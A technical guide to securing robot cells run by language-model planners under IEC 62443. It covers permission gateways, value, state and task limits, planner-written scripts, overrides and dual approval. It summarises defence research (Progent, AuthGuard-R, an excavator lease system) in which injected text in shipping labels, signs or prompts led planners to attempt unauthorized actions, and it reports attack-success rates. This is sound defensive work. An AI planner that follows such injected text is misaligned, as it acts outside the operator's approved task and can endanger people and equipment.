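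| The operator cannot pause the arm when the gateway is down | The gateway is between the operator and the controller |
| The arm moves unevenly only when the gateway is on | A fast control loop passes through the gateway |
| Technicians keep a spare cable beside the gateway | The cell has no approved way to work during a gateway failure |

A gateway log with no refusals may mean that the host program's filter works and the planner issues only permitted commands. It may also mean that someone left the gateway in a trial setting that records commands without blocking them. To find out, the integrator can send a forbidden command from the planner's PC, using the planner's account but not its host program.

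## Adding limits on values, robot state and the approved task

If each command were only allowed or denied, the planner in the example cell could set the arm's speed to 5,000 mm/s as easily as to 500 mm/s. It could also place a box on the conveyor while another box was in the way, or start on a second pallet that nobody had asked it to unload. This is why the permission table already has limits beside some commands and separate columns for the operating modes.

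FR2 neither requires nor prohibits such limits. ISA's examples of actions are reading or writing data, downloading programs and setting configurations. FR2 lets privileges vary with time, location and means of access, but it has no rule for a command's arguments or the robot's state. An integrator can still limit both through a rule-based policy.

An assessor can cite the phrase "assigned responsibilities" in CR 2.1 to demand value limits. If the planner's written duty is to move boxes of up to 12 kg, a system that lets it declare a payload of 40 kg is not enforcing that duty. The supplier can reply that CR 2.1 does not define how detailed the enforcement must be, so the limits should be in the cell's specification.

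### Why input validation is not enough

Requirement 3.5, input validation, looks like a better basis for value limits. It belongs to system integrity (FR3) and applies at all four security levels. Components must check the "syntax, length and content" of input that controls the process or directly affects their actions, which includes a speed sent by the planner.

However, ISA's guidance treats CR 3.5 as a security requirement that does not address human error, including the case that matters most here, "supplying a legitimate integer number which is outside the expected range". The guidance also lists out-of-range values among the things that validation should catch, but only "for a defined field type". This probably means that a component must reject values the field cannot hold, but need not reject values that are unwise for the process. For example, a speed field for whole numbers from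 0 to 10,000 would have to reject −5, 70,000 and "fast", but could accept 5,000 even if nobody has tested the arm above 1,500.

A planner's mistake is not literally a human error, and an assessor could object on that basis. But the guidance is mainly about tampering, and an unintentional software mistake is not tampering either.

CENELEC's draft amendment drops the sentence about legitimate integers and adds semantics, the meaning of a value, to the things worth checking. One of its examples is confusing a decimal point with a comma. In the example cell, a controller that ignored the comma in a payload of "1,2" kg would read it as 12 kg, which is ten times the real weight but still within the planner's limit.

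The draft also limits the requirement to input that can affect the component's security. A supplier could argue that the arm's speed does not affect the controller's security. The acceptance criterion requires only resilience against "invalid input data" and does not specify who decides what is invalid, so the integrator would still have to set the limits.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023) recommends checking that values are within their intended operational ranges, and enforcing those ranges again in the program on the field controller. MITRE links this to CR 3.5, although the advice is broader than ISA's own guidance. In the example cell, the gateway checks the placing height, and the "place box on conveyor" routine on the robot controller can easily check it again in case the gateway has a fault.

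MITRE ATT&CK suggests responding to invalid input by using a predetermined safe value or entering a safe state, and by logging the event or raising an alert. Substituting a value is risky with a planner. If the planner declares a 15 kg payload and the gateway changes it to 12 kg, the arm may lift a 15 kg box while calculating for 12 kg. The gateway should instead refuse the command and give the reason.

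Programmers also need to write range checks carefully, because floating-point numbers, the usual format for decimals, include a special value called NaN ("not a number") that is neither greater nor less than any number. A check that rejects speeds below 100 or above 1,500 therefore accepts NaN, while a check that accepts only speeds of at least 100 and at most 1,500 rejects it.

### The full rule

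The gateway should permit command *c* with arguments *x*, in state *s* and at time *t*, only if four checks succeed:

permit(*c*, *x*, *s*, *t*) = role(*c*) ∧ values(*c*, *x*) ∧ state(*c*, *x*, *s*) ∧ task(*c*, *x*, *s*, *t*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the gateway refuses the command if any check fails. A check also fails if the gateway cannot complete it, for example because a sensor does not respond.

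| Check | What it covers | Example of a refused command |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Commands in the planner's role | Load a program |
| Values | Arguments and combinations of arguments | Set the gripper force to 300 N, above the limit of 250 N |
| State | Operating mode, sensor readings and running totals | Place a box while another box is blocking the conveyor |
| Task | The approved job, robot and period | Pick up a box from a pallet that the operator did not mention |

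#### Combinations of values

Two values can each be within their limits and still be wrong together. The planner may set the gripper force to anything from 50 to 250 N and may handle boxes of up to 12 kg. Suppose the gripper squeezes a box from two sides, and the friction on each side is at most half the squeezing force. At 50 N, the gripper can hold at most 2 × 0.5 × 50 = 50 N. A 12 kg box weighs about 118 N, so it falls.

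The gateway can prevent this by making the minimum force depend on the box. For the same friction, the gripper needs at least 118 N to hold a 12 kg box that is not accelerating. With a 50% margin for movement, the minimum would be about 177 N, which is still below the upper limit.

#### Conditions on the robot's state

In the example cell, "pick up box" should require an empty gripper. "Place box on conveyor" should require a box in the gripper and a free space on the conveyor. These conditions also block some harmful sequences, such as picking up a second box before putting down the first.

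The gateway should read the robot's state from the controller and the sensors, not from the planner, which could wrongly report that the gripper is empty. The reading must also be recent, because a position that is 0.2 seconds old can be off by 200 mm when the arm is moving at 1,000 mm/s.

Every condition can also block legitimate work. A condition that relies on a conveyor sensor could stop the cell several times an hour if the sensor flickers when dust passes, and someone would eventually disable the condition. The integrator should be able to name the harm that each condition prevents.

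### Running totals

Commands that each pass every check can still cause harm together. Suppose the section of conveyor beside the arm has a rated load of 50 kg and has stopped because of a jam further along. The planner places four 12 kg boxes on it, for a total of 48 kg. A fifth box passes every check because its weight is permitted, there is room for it, and the operator asked for the whole pallet, but it brings the load to 60 kg. The safety controller probably won't react, because the arm is moving normally.

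The missing condition is that the load already on the section plus the weight of the next box must not exceed 50 kg. To apply it, the gateway has to keep a running total, adding each box that the arm places and subtracting each box that a sensor detects leaving. There are three easy ways to get this wrong:

- **Trusting the planner's weights.** If the planner declares 5 kg for each 12 kg box, the gateway permits ten boxes. It records 50 kg, but the section is carrying 120 kg. The weight should come from a scale or from the gripper.
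- **Resetting the total.** If the gateway restarts with 48 kg on the conveyor and begins again at zero, it permits four more boxes, for a real load of 96 kg. After a restart it should treat the section as full until the operator confirms that it is empty.
- **Checking two requests at once.** With 36 kg on the section, two simultaneous requests would each seem to bring the load to 48 kg. If the gateway permits both, the load is 60 kg. It has to finish checking and recording one request before it checks the next.

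FR2 does not require adding up the effects of a user's commands. CR 2.7 limits how many sessions a user may have open, but not what the user does in them. A routine that slides a box by at most 100 mm can still move it a metre if the planner calls it ten times. The total distance is therefore worth limiting, as are the number of boxes in a task and the number of attempts to pick up the same box.

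### Checking arguments against a policy

Some of the evidence for checking arguments comes from office software. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks every tool call an AI agent makes, such as a request to send an email. Each rule in its policy allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum or a list of permitted recipients. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the program blocks any call that matches no rule. A similar rule for the example cell could allow the speed command only for values from 100 to 1,000.

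A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. Malicious text could influence those proposals, so Progent checks them with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

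A policy change takes effect automatically if the new policy allows no call that the old one refused. Any other change needs approval. For example, reducing a speed limit from 1,000 to 600 mm/s would take effect automatically, but also raising the maximum placing height would require approval, because the new policy would then allow some placements that the old one refused.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks in which attackers tried to misdirect the agent. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, the attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

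In these tests, Progent automatically approved every request for wider permissions, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the first policy and each request, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to 0%. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so the reviews took little work.

For a permission table, the most relevant comparison is between Progent and a defence that either gave the agent a tool or removed it, without checking the arguments passed to the tool. That defence blocked more legitimate work and stopped fewer attacks than Progent. Shi and colleagues attribute this to its coarseness, since removing a tool can prevent the agent from doing its task, while keeping it can allow the attack.

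Progent does not protect against attacks that use only the permissions the task needs, and it does not handle images. Its conditions cover only the arguments of a call, so the language model would have to rewrite the policy whenever the conveyor's state changed to enforce a rule such as "only if the conveyor is free". A robot gateway should check state separately.

An integrator who copies the design should change two details. Progent also supports fixed policies, which take priority over the policy for the current task. If a fixed rule allows a call, Progent never checks the task's policy. In a robot cell, a call should run only if both policies allow it, so the integrator would write the permission table as forbid rules and put the allow rules in the task's policy. The integrator should also replace the default refusal message, which encourages the agent to try other tools or arguments,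 with an instruction to pause and call the operator.

### Tying permissions to one approved task

A task-bound permission is valid only for one approved task, one robot and one time period. When the operator enters "empty this pallet", the permission could contain the following fields.

| Field | Value in the example cell |
|---|---|
| Robot | This arm, identified by its serial number |
| Requested by | The night-shift operator |
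| Commands | The 14 in the permission table |
| Source and destination | Pallet position 1, conveyor 1 |
| Limits | At most 40 boxes and 1,000 mm/s |
| State conditions | Automatic mode, no active fault |
| Valid | 22:10 to 22:40, or until the pallet is empty |

The signed statement from the operator's login screen can carry these fields to the gateway. A task-bound permission can narrow what the permission table allows but never extend it.

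In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) propose and test a similar system for robots with language-model planners. They are concerned with actions that are physically safe but unauthorized. For example, a delivery robot with a package for Room 101 could read a sign and take the package to Room 103 instead. A safety check alone could accept the trip because the robot would hit nothing and break no speed limit.

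AuthGuard-R turns the operator's request into a structured mission, which the operator confirms and signs digitally. The mission names the robot, actions, objects, regions, limits, state conditions and expiry time. When the planner proposes an action, AuthGuard-R converts it into a standard form and checks the mission's signature, its expiry and the robot's identity. It then checks whether the action belongs to Π<sub>M</sub>(*s*, *t*), the set of actions that mission M authorizes in state *s* at time *t*. A separate safety gate checks for physical danger, and the robot may act only if both AuthGuard-R and the safety gate accept the action.

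AuthGuard-R also tracks where each value came from. Text in a camera image can describe the surroundings, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor can change the destination.

#### The AuthGuard-R trials

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorized actions that were physically safe and seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven unauthorized actions, as expected. With both gates, the system refused all eleven and accepted the seven legitimate actions.

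They then ran 240 trials with real planners. Each trial included untrusted text meant to change the mission, for example by naming a different object or destination. The wording was either fixed or adapted to the planner's earlier replies.

| Planner's model | Wording | Trials | Planner followed the change | AuthGuard-R refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 60 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adapted | 60 | 12 | 12 |
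| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adapted | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Total | | 240 | 109 | 109 |

Many of the 109 refusals are repeats of the same case. The trials covered six kinds of change with ten repetitions each, and a fixed rule gives the same result every time. In the other 131 trials the planner did not follow the change, so the gate had nothing to refuse.

Depending on the model and wording, the planner followed the change in 18% to 83% of trials, but the gate worked equally well in each case. An owner who replaces the planner's model therefore doesn't need to rely on the new one to resist misleading text.

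The tests included only seven legitimate actions, so it is hard to know how often AuthGuard-R would block useful work. The system has not yet controlled a robot, even a simulated one. Chepuri and Srivastava plan to add a simulator and a ROS 2 control loop.

One early run let an unwanted action through. The robot was supposed to return to its base only when its battery was low, but the signed mission did not include that condition, so AuthGuard-R accepted the return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, AuthGuard-R refused the same action. The gateway in the example cell would have the same problem if the integrator forgot to require a free space on the conveyor.

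### Approvals that go out of date

A permission can become invalid a second after the gateway checks it. In the example cell, the operator might close the conveyor while the arm is carrying a box towards it.

Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, studied this problem with a simulated 30-tonne excavator. When their gateway approves an action, it issues a lease, a signed permission that works only once. The lease covers the action, the exact movement that software has generated for it, the operator's current instructions and the machine's position, and it has an expiry time. Before the movement starts, the gateway goes through five steps:

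1. Check that the lease is genuine, unexpired and unused.
2. Compare the action, movement and instructions with those in the lease.
3. Check that the operator's permission still applies.
4. Check that the joints have not drifted too far since the approval.
5. Mark the lease as used and send the movement.

The gateway blocks changes to the permission during these steps, so nobody can withdraw it between the check and when the movement starts. During the movement, the gateway repeats the check every 10 milliseconds. If the permission is no longer valid, the gateway requests a controlled stop, and the machine needs a new lease before it can continue.

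#### Unauthorized and legitimate requests

In the main test, Heydari Shahna and colleagues ran 552 attack cases and 120 benign ones against each of 14 versions of the gateway, including these six.

| Checks in the gateway | Unauthorized movements started |
|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| Physical limits | 504 |
| Mission limits | 240 |
| Mission and physical limits | 240 |
| Full checks at approval, only the token's validity at the start | 120 |
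| Complete method | 0 |

The remaining 48 attack cases could not produce an unauthorized movement under any version. Physical checks did not stop any unauthorized movements, which matches the result for AuthGuard-R's safety gate. Full checks at approval were not enough either, because a permission could be withdrawn or a different movement substituted before the robot started moving.

The complete method also accepted all 120 benign cases. A stricter version, which required the machine to be in exactly the position it was in at approval, stopped every attack but rejected 24 benign cases because the machine had drifted by a harmless 4 mm. State conditions on a real robot therefore need a tolerance.

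The gateway took a median of 0.50 milliseconds per case, and 2.58 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases. Both figures are well below the 20 milliseconds per command assumed for the example cell's gateway.

Some cells need only part of the method. In a smaller test with two language-model planners and misleading prompts, mission and physical limits together were enough to stop every unauthorized command. The lease adds protection when time passes between approval and movement, or when someone can replace the approved movement. For short, tested routines on a fixed arm, checking the full rule immediately before each routine may be enough.

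#### Stopping partway through a movement

Heydari Shahna and colleagues also closed the dumping site while the excavator was carrying a load. With a gateway that checked permission only at the start, the machine dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil on the closed site. The complete method reduced the maximum to 0.33 cubic metres. It prevented dumping entirely when the site closed before the bucket began to empty, but it could not stop soil that was already falling. In the example cell, the equivalent is a box that the gripper has already released.

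The type of stop matters too. Freezing the excavator's target position left slightly less soil on the closed site than a controlled stop did, at most 0.24 cubic metres. But when the machine was swinging with a full bucket, freezing overloaded the swing drive and made the machine swing back by up to 24.9 degrees. The controlled stop limited the swing back to 0.05 degrees.

An integrator faces a similar choice under requirement 3.6, deterministic output. A component must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state when it cannot maintain normal operation. ISA's options include cutting power and holding the last good value. Some grippers would drop the box if they lost power, so the example cell should keep the gripper closed while the arm stops.

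These results come only from simulation, and the simulation paused while the software calculated each stop. The calculation took a median of 142 milliseconds. A real machine would keep moving during that time, and a gripper travelling at 1,000 mm/s would move 142 mm. The example cell should use the robot controller's own stop function, which needs no calculation by the gateway.

### What each method has to trust

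None of the three methods trusts the planner, but each relies on other people and equipment.

| Method | What it has to trust |
|---|---|
| Progent | The user's request, the person who approves wider permissions, and the checking program, which every tool call must pass through |
| AuthGuard-R | The signed mission and the signing keys, the conversion of the planner's output into standard form, the clock, the register of completed missions, the estimate of the robot's state, and both gates |
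| Excavator lease | The operator and the stored instructions, the software that generates and checks movements, the sensors and clock, and the gateway as the only route to the machine |

The robot's state is probably the hardest of these to get right. As Chepuri and Srivastava note, if a robot's location system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, a correct check can approve an action in the wrong place. In the example cell, a dirty sensor could report a free space on a full conveyor. Someone who can alter sensor readings on the network can also defeat a state condition without influencing the planner.

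IEC 62443 helps protect against altered sensor readings. Requirement 3.1, communication integrity, requires transmitted information to be protected at every security level (SL), and ISA's guidance gives altered sensor measurements as an example of an attack. From SL 2, a component must also be able to verify that the information it receives is authentic. The integrator should apply both protections to the connections between the sensors and the gateway. They do not help with a dirty sensor, which sends an authentic but wrong reading.

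The gateway's clock and its register of completed tasks also need protection. If someone sets the clock back by a day, yesterday's task permissions can become valid again. Restoring the gateway from an old backup can have the same effect, because the backup may list a finished task as still active. After any restore, the owner should cancel all open task permissions and have the operator request the current task again.

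## Controlling programs that the planner writes

The gateway's full rule checks one command at a time, but some planners write a whole program and send it to the robot to run. If the gateway treats the program as the argument of a single "run script" command, the limits on speed and payload don't apply to anything inside it.

*Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner of this kind connected to a simulated ABB robot. A language model uses ABB's manual and 106 tested examples from a vehicle manufacturer to write a program in RAPID, ABB's robot language. Other software uploads the program to the simulated controller, runs it and returns any errors to the model, which corrects the program and tries again.

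A RAPID program that lifts a box can be this short:

```
MODULE LiftBox
  PROC main()
    MoveJ above_box, v500, z10, gripper;
    MoveL at_box, v100, fine, gripper;
    SetDO grip, 1;
    WaitTime 0.5;
    MoveL above_box, v100, fine, gripper;
  ENDPROC
ENDMODULE
```

The arm moves to a point above the box at 500 mm/s, then straight down at 100 mm/s, and stops exactly at the box. SetDO switches on the output signal that closes the gripper. After half a second, the arm lifts the box. The positions, the tool and the signal are defined elsewhere in the controller.

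The planner in the example cell could not send this program, because its permission table does not let it load or edit programs. An owner might want to relax that rule, for example so that a script can keep boxes moving while the connection to a cloud model is slow.

### What permission to run a script includes

If the example cell had an ABB controller, a script could use instructions that have the same effects as commands the planner is not allowed to send.

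| RAPID instruction | What it does | Planner's permission for the same action |
|---|---|---|
| MoveJ, MoveL | Moves the gripper to any position in reach | None |
| MoveAbsJ | Moves the joints to given angles | None |
| GripLoad | Sets the payload | 0–12 kg only |
| Load | Loads another program module | None |
| MotionSup | Can turn off collision detection, on robots with that option | None |
| SocketConnect | Opens a network connection | None |

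Permission to run scripts therefore allows almost everything the language can do. The safety controller still limits the arm, and some controllers restrict what a program may change, but the permission table has little effect. Zhou and colleagues gave their model 16 tools, including separate ones for running programs, accessing signals and accessing variables. An integrator who withheld the signal and variable tools but left the one for running programs would achieve little, because a RAPID program can change signals and variables itself.

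Programs written in robot languages can also do much more than move the robot. Trend Micro's *Rogue Automation*, a 2020 study of eight manufacturers' programming environments, describes a robot app that was a complete web server. Also in 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Robot Motion Servers*, an alert about programs that run on the robot controller and accept target positions from the network. A flaw in some of these programs let an attacker on an adjacent network run any code. A planner that wrote such a program would add an interface that is not on the integrator's list.

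Some planners write scripts that run outside the robot controller. *IMR-LLM* (2026) describes earlier systems in which a model writes Python code that combines ready-made robot actions. If that code runs on the planner's own PC, each action can reach the gateway as an ordinary command, and the full rule still applies. The code could misuse the PC itself, so it should run under the planner's restricted operating-system account. Scripts that run on the robot controller are harder to control.

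### Whether the script is mobile code

IEC 62443 has a requirement for mobile code, but it is unclear whether a planner's script counts as mobile code. ISA's 2018 text, which matches the 2019 IEC edition, defines mobile code as a "program transferred between assets that can be executed without explicit installation by the recipient". Its examples, such as JavaScript, Flash animations and Microsoft Office macros, come from web pages and office software.

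CENELEC's unpublished draft amendment widens the definition to "code or script loaded, transferred or entered from a source external to the component" but keeps the condition about explicit installation. It also adds shell scripts "and other scripting languages" to the examples. This wording would cover robot languages that work in the same way.

| How the code arrives | 2018/2019 definition | 2026 draft |
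|---|---|---|
| The controller runs each statement as the planner sends it | Probably mobile code, if one statement is a "program" | Mobile code |
| The planner uploads a program, loads it and starts it | Depends on whether loading counts as installation | The same question remains, but "loaded" favours mobile code |
| A cloud model writes Python for the planner's PC | Probably mobile code | Mobile code |
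| A model on the planner's PC writes Python for the same PC | Probably not | Depends on where the component ends |
| An engineer installs a tested program | Not mobile code | Not mobile code |

Neither text defines "explicit installation", so a supplier can argue that loading a RAPID module installs it. An assessor can reply that nobody decided to install anything if the planner uploads, loads and starts the module within a second. The assessor's reading fits the purpose of the requirement better, because the danger of mobile code is that it runs before anyone has considered it.

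Suppliers seem not to treat ordinary control programs as mobile code. PLCnext Technology's *IEC 62443-4-2 compliance list* covers programmable controllers with an SL 2 certificate and has no entry for mobile code. It gives no reason, but the supplier may count its customers' programs as installed software. Nerve's *IEC 62443-4-2 and security requirements for Workloads*, for a platform that runs industrial software, distinguishes the two more clearly. It requires programs written for the CODESYS control system to prevent the use of mobile code, while Nerve checks the integrity of the programs themselves when it deploys them. Guidance for PLC programmers on Inst Tools, an instrumentation website, also puts integrity checks on control programs under requirement 3.4, software and information integrity.

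The label matters less than this disagreement suggests, because requirement 3.4 also calls for integrity checks from SL 1 and authenticity checks from SL 2. It mainly lacks a rule about who may transfer code, which requirement 2.1 can supply as an ordinary permission. The integrator should still ask the supplier in writing which requirement the evaluator applied to the script interface, because a supplier could otherwise leave the interface out of both.

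### What the requirements demand

SR 2.4 covers the whole control system. In the 2018/2019 text of part 4-2, each component type has its own version: SAR 2.4 for software applications, EDR 2.4 for embedded devices, HDR 2.4 for host devices and NDR 2.4 for network devices. Each level below is the lowest at which the capability applies.

| Capability | SR 2.4 | Component versions |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent or control execution | SL 1 | SL 1 |
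| Control the transfer of code | SL 1 | SL 1, by user |
| Check that nobody has altered the code | SL 3 | SL 1 |
| Check where the code came from | SL 1 | SL 2 |
| Monitor the use of mobile code | SL 1 | – |
| Check what the code does | – | – |

The component versions are almost identical. Those for software applications and network devices require control over users' transfers in both directions, but those for embedded and host devices require it only for uploads. EDR 2.4, the embedded device version, therefore requires a robot controller to be able to stop the planner from uploading a program, but does not address copying one from the controller.

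All four mobile code requirements apply only if the component "utilizes" mobile code technologies, so SEW-Eurodrive could mark EDR 2.4 as not relevant to its drive. CENELEC's draft merges them into one requirement, CR 2.4, which covers both directions for every type of component. It applies to any component that can use mobile code, so a robot manufacturer could no longer avoid it by shipping the robot with its script interface switched off. The merged text still refers to "the software application" in places, apparently a leftover from SAR 2.4.

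Restricting which users may transfer scripts is the most valuable control for a planner. An owner who doesn't want scripts can deny the planner that permission, and the other checks then hardly matter.

### Why a harmful script can pass

Suppose the owner does allow scripts, and the planner writes v5000 instead of v500 in the program above. The planner signs the program with its own key and sends it. The controller calculates a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that nobody has altered it, then checks the signature to confirm that the program came from the planner. Both checks pass, so the controller runs the program and commands the arm to move at ten times the intended speed.

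The result would be the same if misleading text on a shipping label had caused the planner to write the program, because the planner would still be its true author.

PLCnext Technology's *Secure by default* describes how to set up an integrity check for a controller's programs. An engineer adds a signing certificate to the project and the matching root certificates to the controller, then turns the check on. The company's *Checking project data integrity* lists the possible errors as a missing manifest, an unsupported fingerprint method, a wrong fingerprint, a file that does not belong to the project and a missing file. None of these errors depends on what the program would do. Without the product's Security Profile, a failed check produces only a warning by default, so the integrator should make sure that it blocks the program.

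These checks suit the situation Trend Micro describes, in which field experts write the robot's programs. If an expert has tested a program, the remaining worry is that someone changes or replaces it before it reaches the robot. A program written by a planner may not have been tested at all.

ISA's guidance comes closest to covering the content of mobile code. It says that control procedures should prevent the "development, acquisition or introduction of unacceptable mobile code", so an assessor could ask who decides that a planner's script is acceptable. CENELEC's draft drops that sentence and adds an aim to the requirement, to "reduce potential negative impact of mobile code on the intended functionality". However, its acceptance criteria test only execution, transfer, integrity and authenticity.

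An assessor can also cite EDR 3.2, which requires an embedded device, from SL 1, to be able to prevent the installation and execution of "unauthorized software". If the owner's policy authorizes only programs that have passed a review, a new script from the planner is unauthorized until someone reviews it. But the owner has to write that policy, since EDR 3.2 doesn't define what makes software acceptable. Input validation under CR 3.5 is no substitute for the review, because a script can be valid RAPID and still be dangerous.

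### Four remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved routines only | Any new code | Tested routines in a bad order or with bad values | The planner can't handle a job without a routine |
| Restricted interpreter | Every call outside a short list | Bad combinations of allowed calls | Someone has to write and maintain the interpreter |
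| Automatic analysis | Errors that the rules or simulation cover | Everything else | Tools for each robot language and an accurate model of the cell |
| Human review and signature | Errors that the reviewer notices | Errors that only appear when the program runs | Time for every new script |

**Approved routines.** The example cell already works this way, so its planner never sends code.

An interpreter is a program that reads a script and carries it out line by line. A restricted interpreter accepts only a few calls and rejects the whole script if it contains anything else. Searching an ordinary script for forbidden words does not give the same protection, because RAPID lets a program assemble a procedure's name while running and then call it, so the forbidden name may not appear in the text.

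**Automatic analysis.** Software can examine a script without running it (static analysis) or run it in a simulation. *OTRazor* (Maggi and Pogliani, 2020) presents static analysis for finding vulnerable logic and hidden malware in robot programs. It also lists eight manufacturers' languages, all different, so an analyser for ABB's RAPID does not work on KUKA's KRL. Static analysis also has a theoretical limit, because Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no analyser can answer questions about behaviour correctly for every possible program. A cautious analyser therefore has to refuse any script it cannot decide on, including some good ones.

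Simulation can catch mistakes that are not visible in a program's text. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the planner reused a release height set for 100 mm tall boxes on boxes 200 mm tall. This put the suction tool 60 mm below the top of the box, and the box did not come off. The program passed the structural checks because it was valid and every position was within reach. The simulation revealed the fault because the box was not resting on the pallet afterwards.

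In another test, a program placed six of 14 blocks before a wrist joint went out of range. A simulation of only the first few blocks would have missed this error. These are case studies in one simulated cell, which Zhou and colleagues built by hand before the tests, without a safety controller. They show that simulation finds errors that reading the program misses, but they do not measure how many errors simulation misses.

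Under human review, an engineer reads each script and signs its exact text, and the controller runs only scripts with the engineer's signature. The authenticity check then becomes useful because it proves that a reviewer approved the code, not just that the planner wrote it. MITRE's *Code Signing* advises keeping the signing keys for project files where they are not easily accessible on the same system. If the reviewer's key were on the planner's PC, the planner might be able to approve its own scripts.

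Review is too slow for scripts that change constantly. If the planner writes a new script for each of 300 boxes an hour and each review takes two minutes, the cell would need ten engineers reviewing without a break. Review works well for a script that the planner writes once for a new type of box. After the script has been simulated and signed, it can be used like any other approved routine.

### A restricted interpreter for the example cell

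If the owner wants the planner to send one script for a whole pallet, the best place for the interpreter is the gateway, which can turn each line into an ordinary command. The robot controller then never receives the script, and the planner still has no permission to load programs.

The script language needs only the planner's 14 permitted commands, a loop and a simple condition. A script might be:

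```
repeat up to 40 times until pallet_empty:
    move_above_next_box
    pick_up_box
    place_box height=40
```

There is no instruction for opening a file or a network connection, so no script can request one. The gateway handles the script in four steps:

1. Read the whole script and refuse it if any word is not part of the language.
2. Check every command and fixed value against the permission table before the arm moves.
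3. Carry out the commands one at a time, applying the full rule immediately before each one.
4. If a check fails, end the script, pause the arm with the gripper closed and call the operator.

The third step is necessary because the conveyor may be free when the script starts but full 12 boxes later. The script language should have no way to handle a refusal. Otherwise, a planner could write a loop that retries until a check passes.

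Loops need a limit as well. One loop of 40 repetitions at 12 seconds per box takes eight minutes. Three nested loops of 40 repetitions each would place 64,000 boxes and take almost nine days. The task permission would end the script long before that, but forbidding nested loops is simpler.

Moving the interpreter to the gateway also moves the mobile code requirement there, because the gateway now runs code from another component. The gateway must accept scripts only from the planner's account and check that they arrive unaltered. From SL 2, it must also check that they are authentic. For code that a host device runs as soon as it arrives, ISA's guidance accepts a secure connection that provides these protections. The encrypted connection between the planner and the gateway can therefore protect the scripts without a separate signature on each one.

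The interpreter would not have caught the suction error in Zhou and colleagues' test, because a release height of 40 mm is a permitted value and was wrong only for that box. The "place box on conveyor" routine should measure the box and calculate the height, so that the integrator could remove the height from the script language.

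## Human approval, override and withdrawal of access

When the gateway rejects a command, it pauses the arm and calls the operator, who may need more rights than usual to fix the problem. Supervisor override and dual approval are two IEC 62443 enhancements for situations that depend on people's judgement. Both apply only at high security levels and need extra rules when one of the users is a planner.

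### Supervisor override

Suppose the arm has wedged a box between the pallet and the fence. The operator can only start the arm, stop it and clear faults, and so needs permission to move the arm. With supervisor override, available from SL 3, the supervisor could give that permission for five minutes, or until the arm is back at its starting position.

The requirement does not restrict who gains extra freedom from an override. Only a note in ISA's text identifies that person as an operator. CENELEC's draft applies the requirement to every authentication capability of a component, including software logins. A controller could therefore meet the requirement with an override that loosens the limits on every open session, including the planner's.

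The planner's rights should stay the same during an override. The owner granted them after testing the planner on normal work, not emergencies. The planner is also much faster than a person. At ten commands per 12-second box, it could send 250 commands in five minutes, too many for anyone to follow. If overrides widened the planner's rights, an outsider could widen them by provoking an apparent emergency.

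An override can indirectly give the planner extra rights, because the gateway also checks what the operator may request. If an override gives the operator an engineer's request permissions, a task the operator has already started could speed up from 1,000 to 1,500 mm/s. The gateway should therefore suspend the planner's task when an override begins and require a new request afterwards.

An owner who wants the planner to help in an emergency can add a tested routine, such as "lower box and retreat", to the permission table. Engineers can't test beforehand what a planner might improvise during an override.

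### Dual approval

The planner may not take any of the actions that need approval from two people, so none of its 14 permitted commands requires such approval.

| Action in the example cell | Who approves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change safety settings | Two people | A mistake removes protection from everyone near the arm |
| Load or edit a program, including an approved routine | Two people | Affects every later task |
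| Change the tool definition or reassign inputs and outputs | Two people | Can defeat a speed limit or disconnect a sensor |
| Change the gateway's permission table | Two people | Could give the planner any command |
| Run above 1,000 mm/s | One engineer | Still within the tested range |
| Clear a fault | The operator, after looking at the arm | One person at the cell can judge this |
| Pause or emergency stop | Nobody | A delay could injure someone |

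CENELEC's draft changes the test for dual approval from a serious impact on the industrial process to a serious impact on the "essential functions", which are mainly safety, control and the operator's ability to see and manipulate the equipment. Changes to safety settings qualify under both tests. It is less clear whether a program that sends boxes to the wrong conveyor qualifies under the draft, because it disrupts the warehouse while all three functions keep working.

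Neither version requires both approvers to be human. Because "user" includes software, a supplier could count the planner's request as the first approval and the operator's click as the second, which would leave only one independent check. A planner that has misread a shipping label will approve the resulting action for the same reason it proposed it. A second copy of the same planner would probably repeat the mistake.

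Human approvers can lack independence too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating roles so that nobody approves an output they benefit from. For example, a shift leader with a target for boxes per hour is a poor choice to approve a higher robot speed.

The system also has to tell the two approvers apart. From SL 2 upward, a component must be able to identify each person uniquely, but at SL 1 several people may share an account, so one person could approve twice.

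### When a product has neither function

Some products lack these functions. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a conformity table for version 3.20 of a control-room software package, lists "Fail" for supervisor override, dual approval and concurrent session control. The package meets the base requirement of CR 2.1 and its first two enhancements. The three functions it fails are required only from SL 3 or SL 4, so it can still suit an SL 2 system.

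The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source Linux base for industrial products, does not support dual approval. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-2* gives the reason as "This is for SL-4". The same document marks supervisor override as supported, but its recommendations leave the implementation to the application developer. A robot manufacturer that builds on the platform therefore has the tools for an override but still has to create the function. Neither product is a robot controller, so an integrator should check the conformity table of the controller itself.

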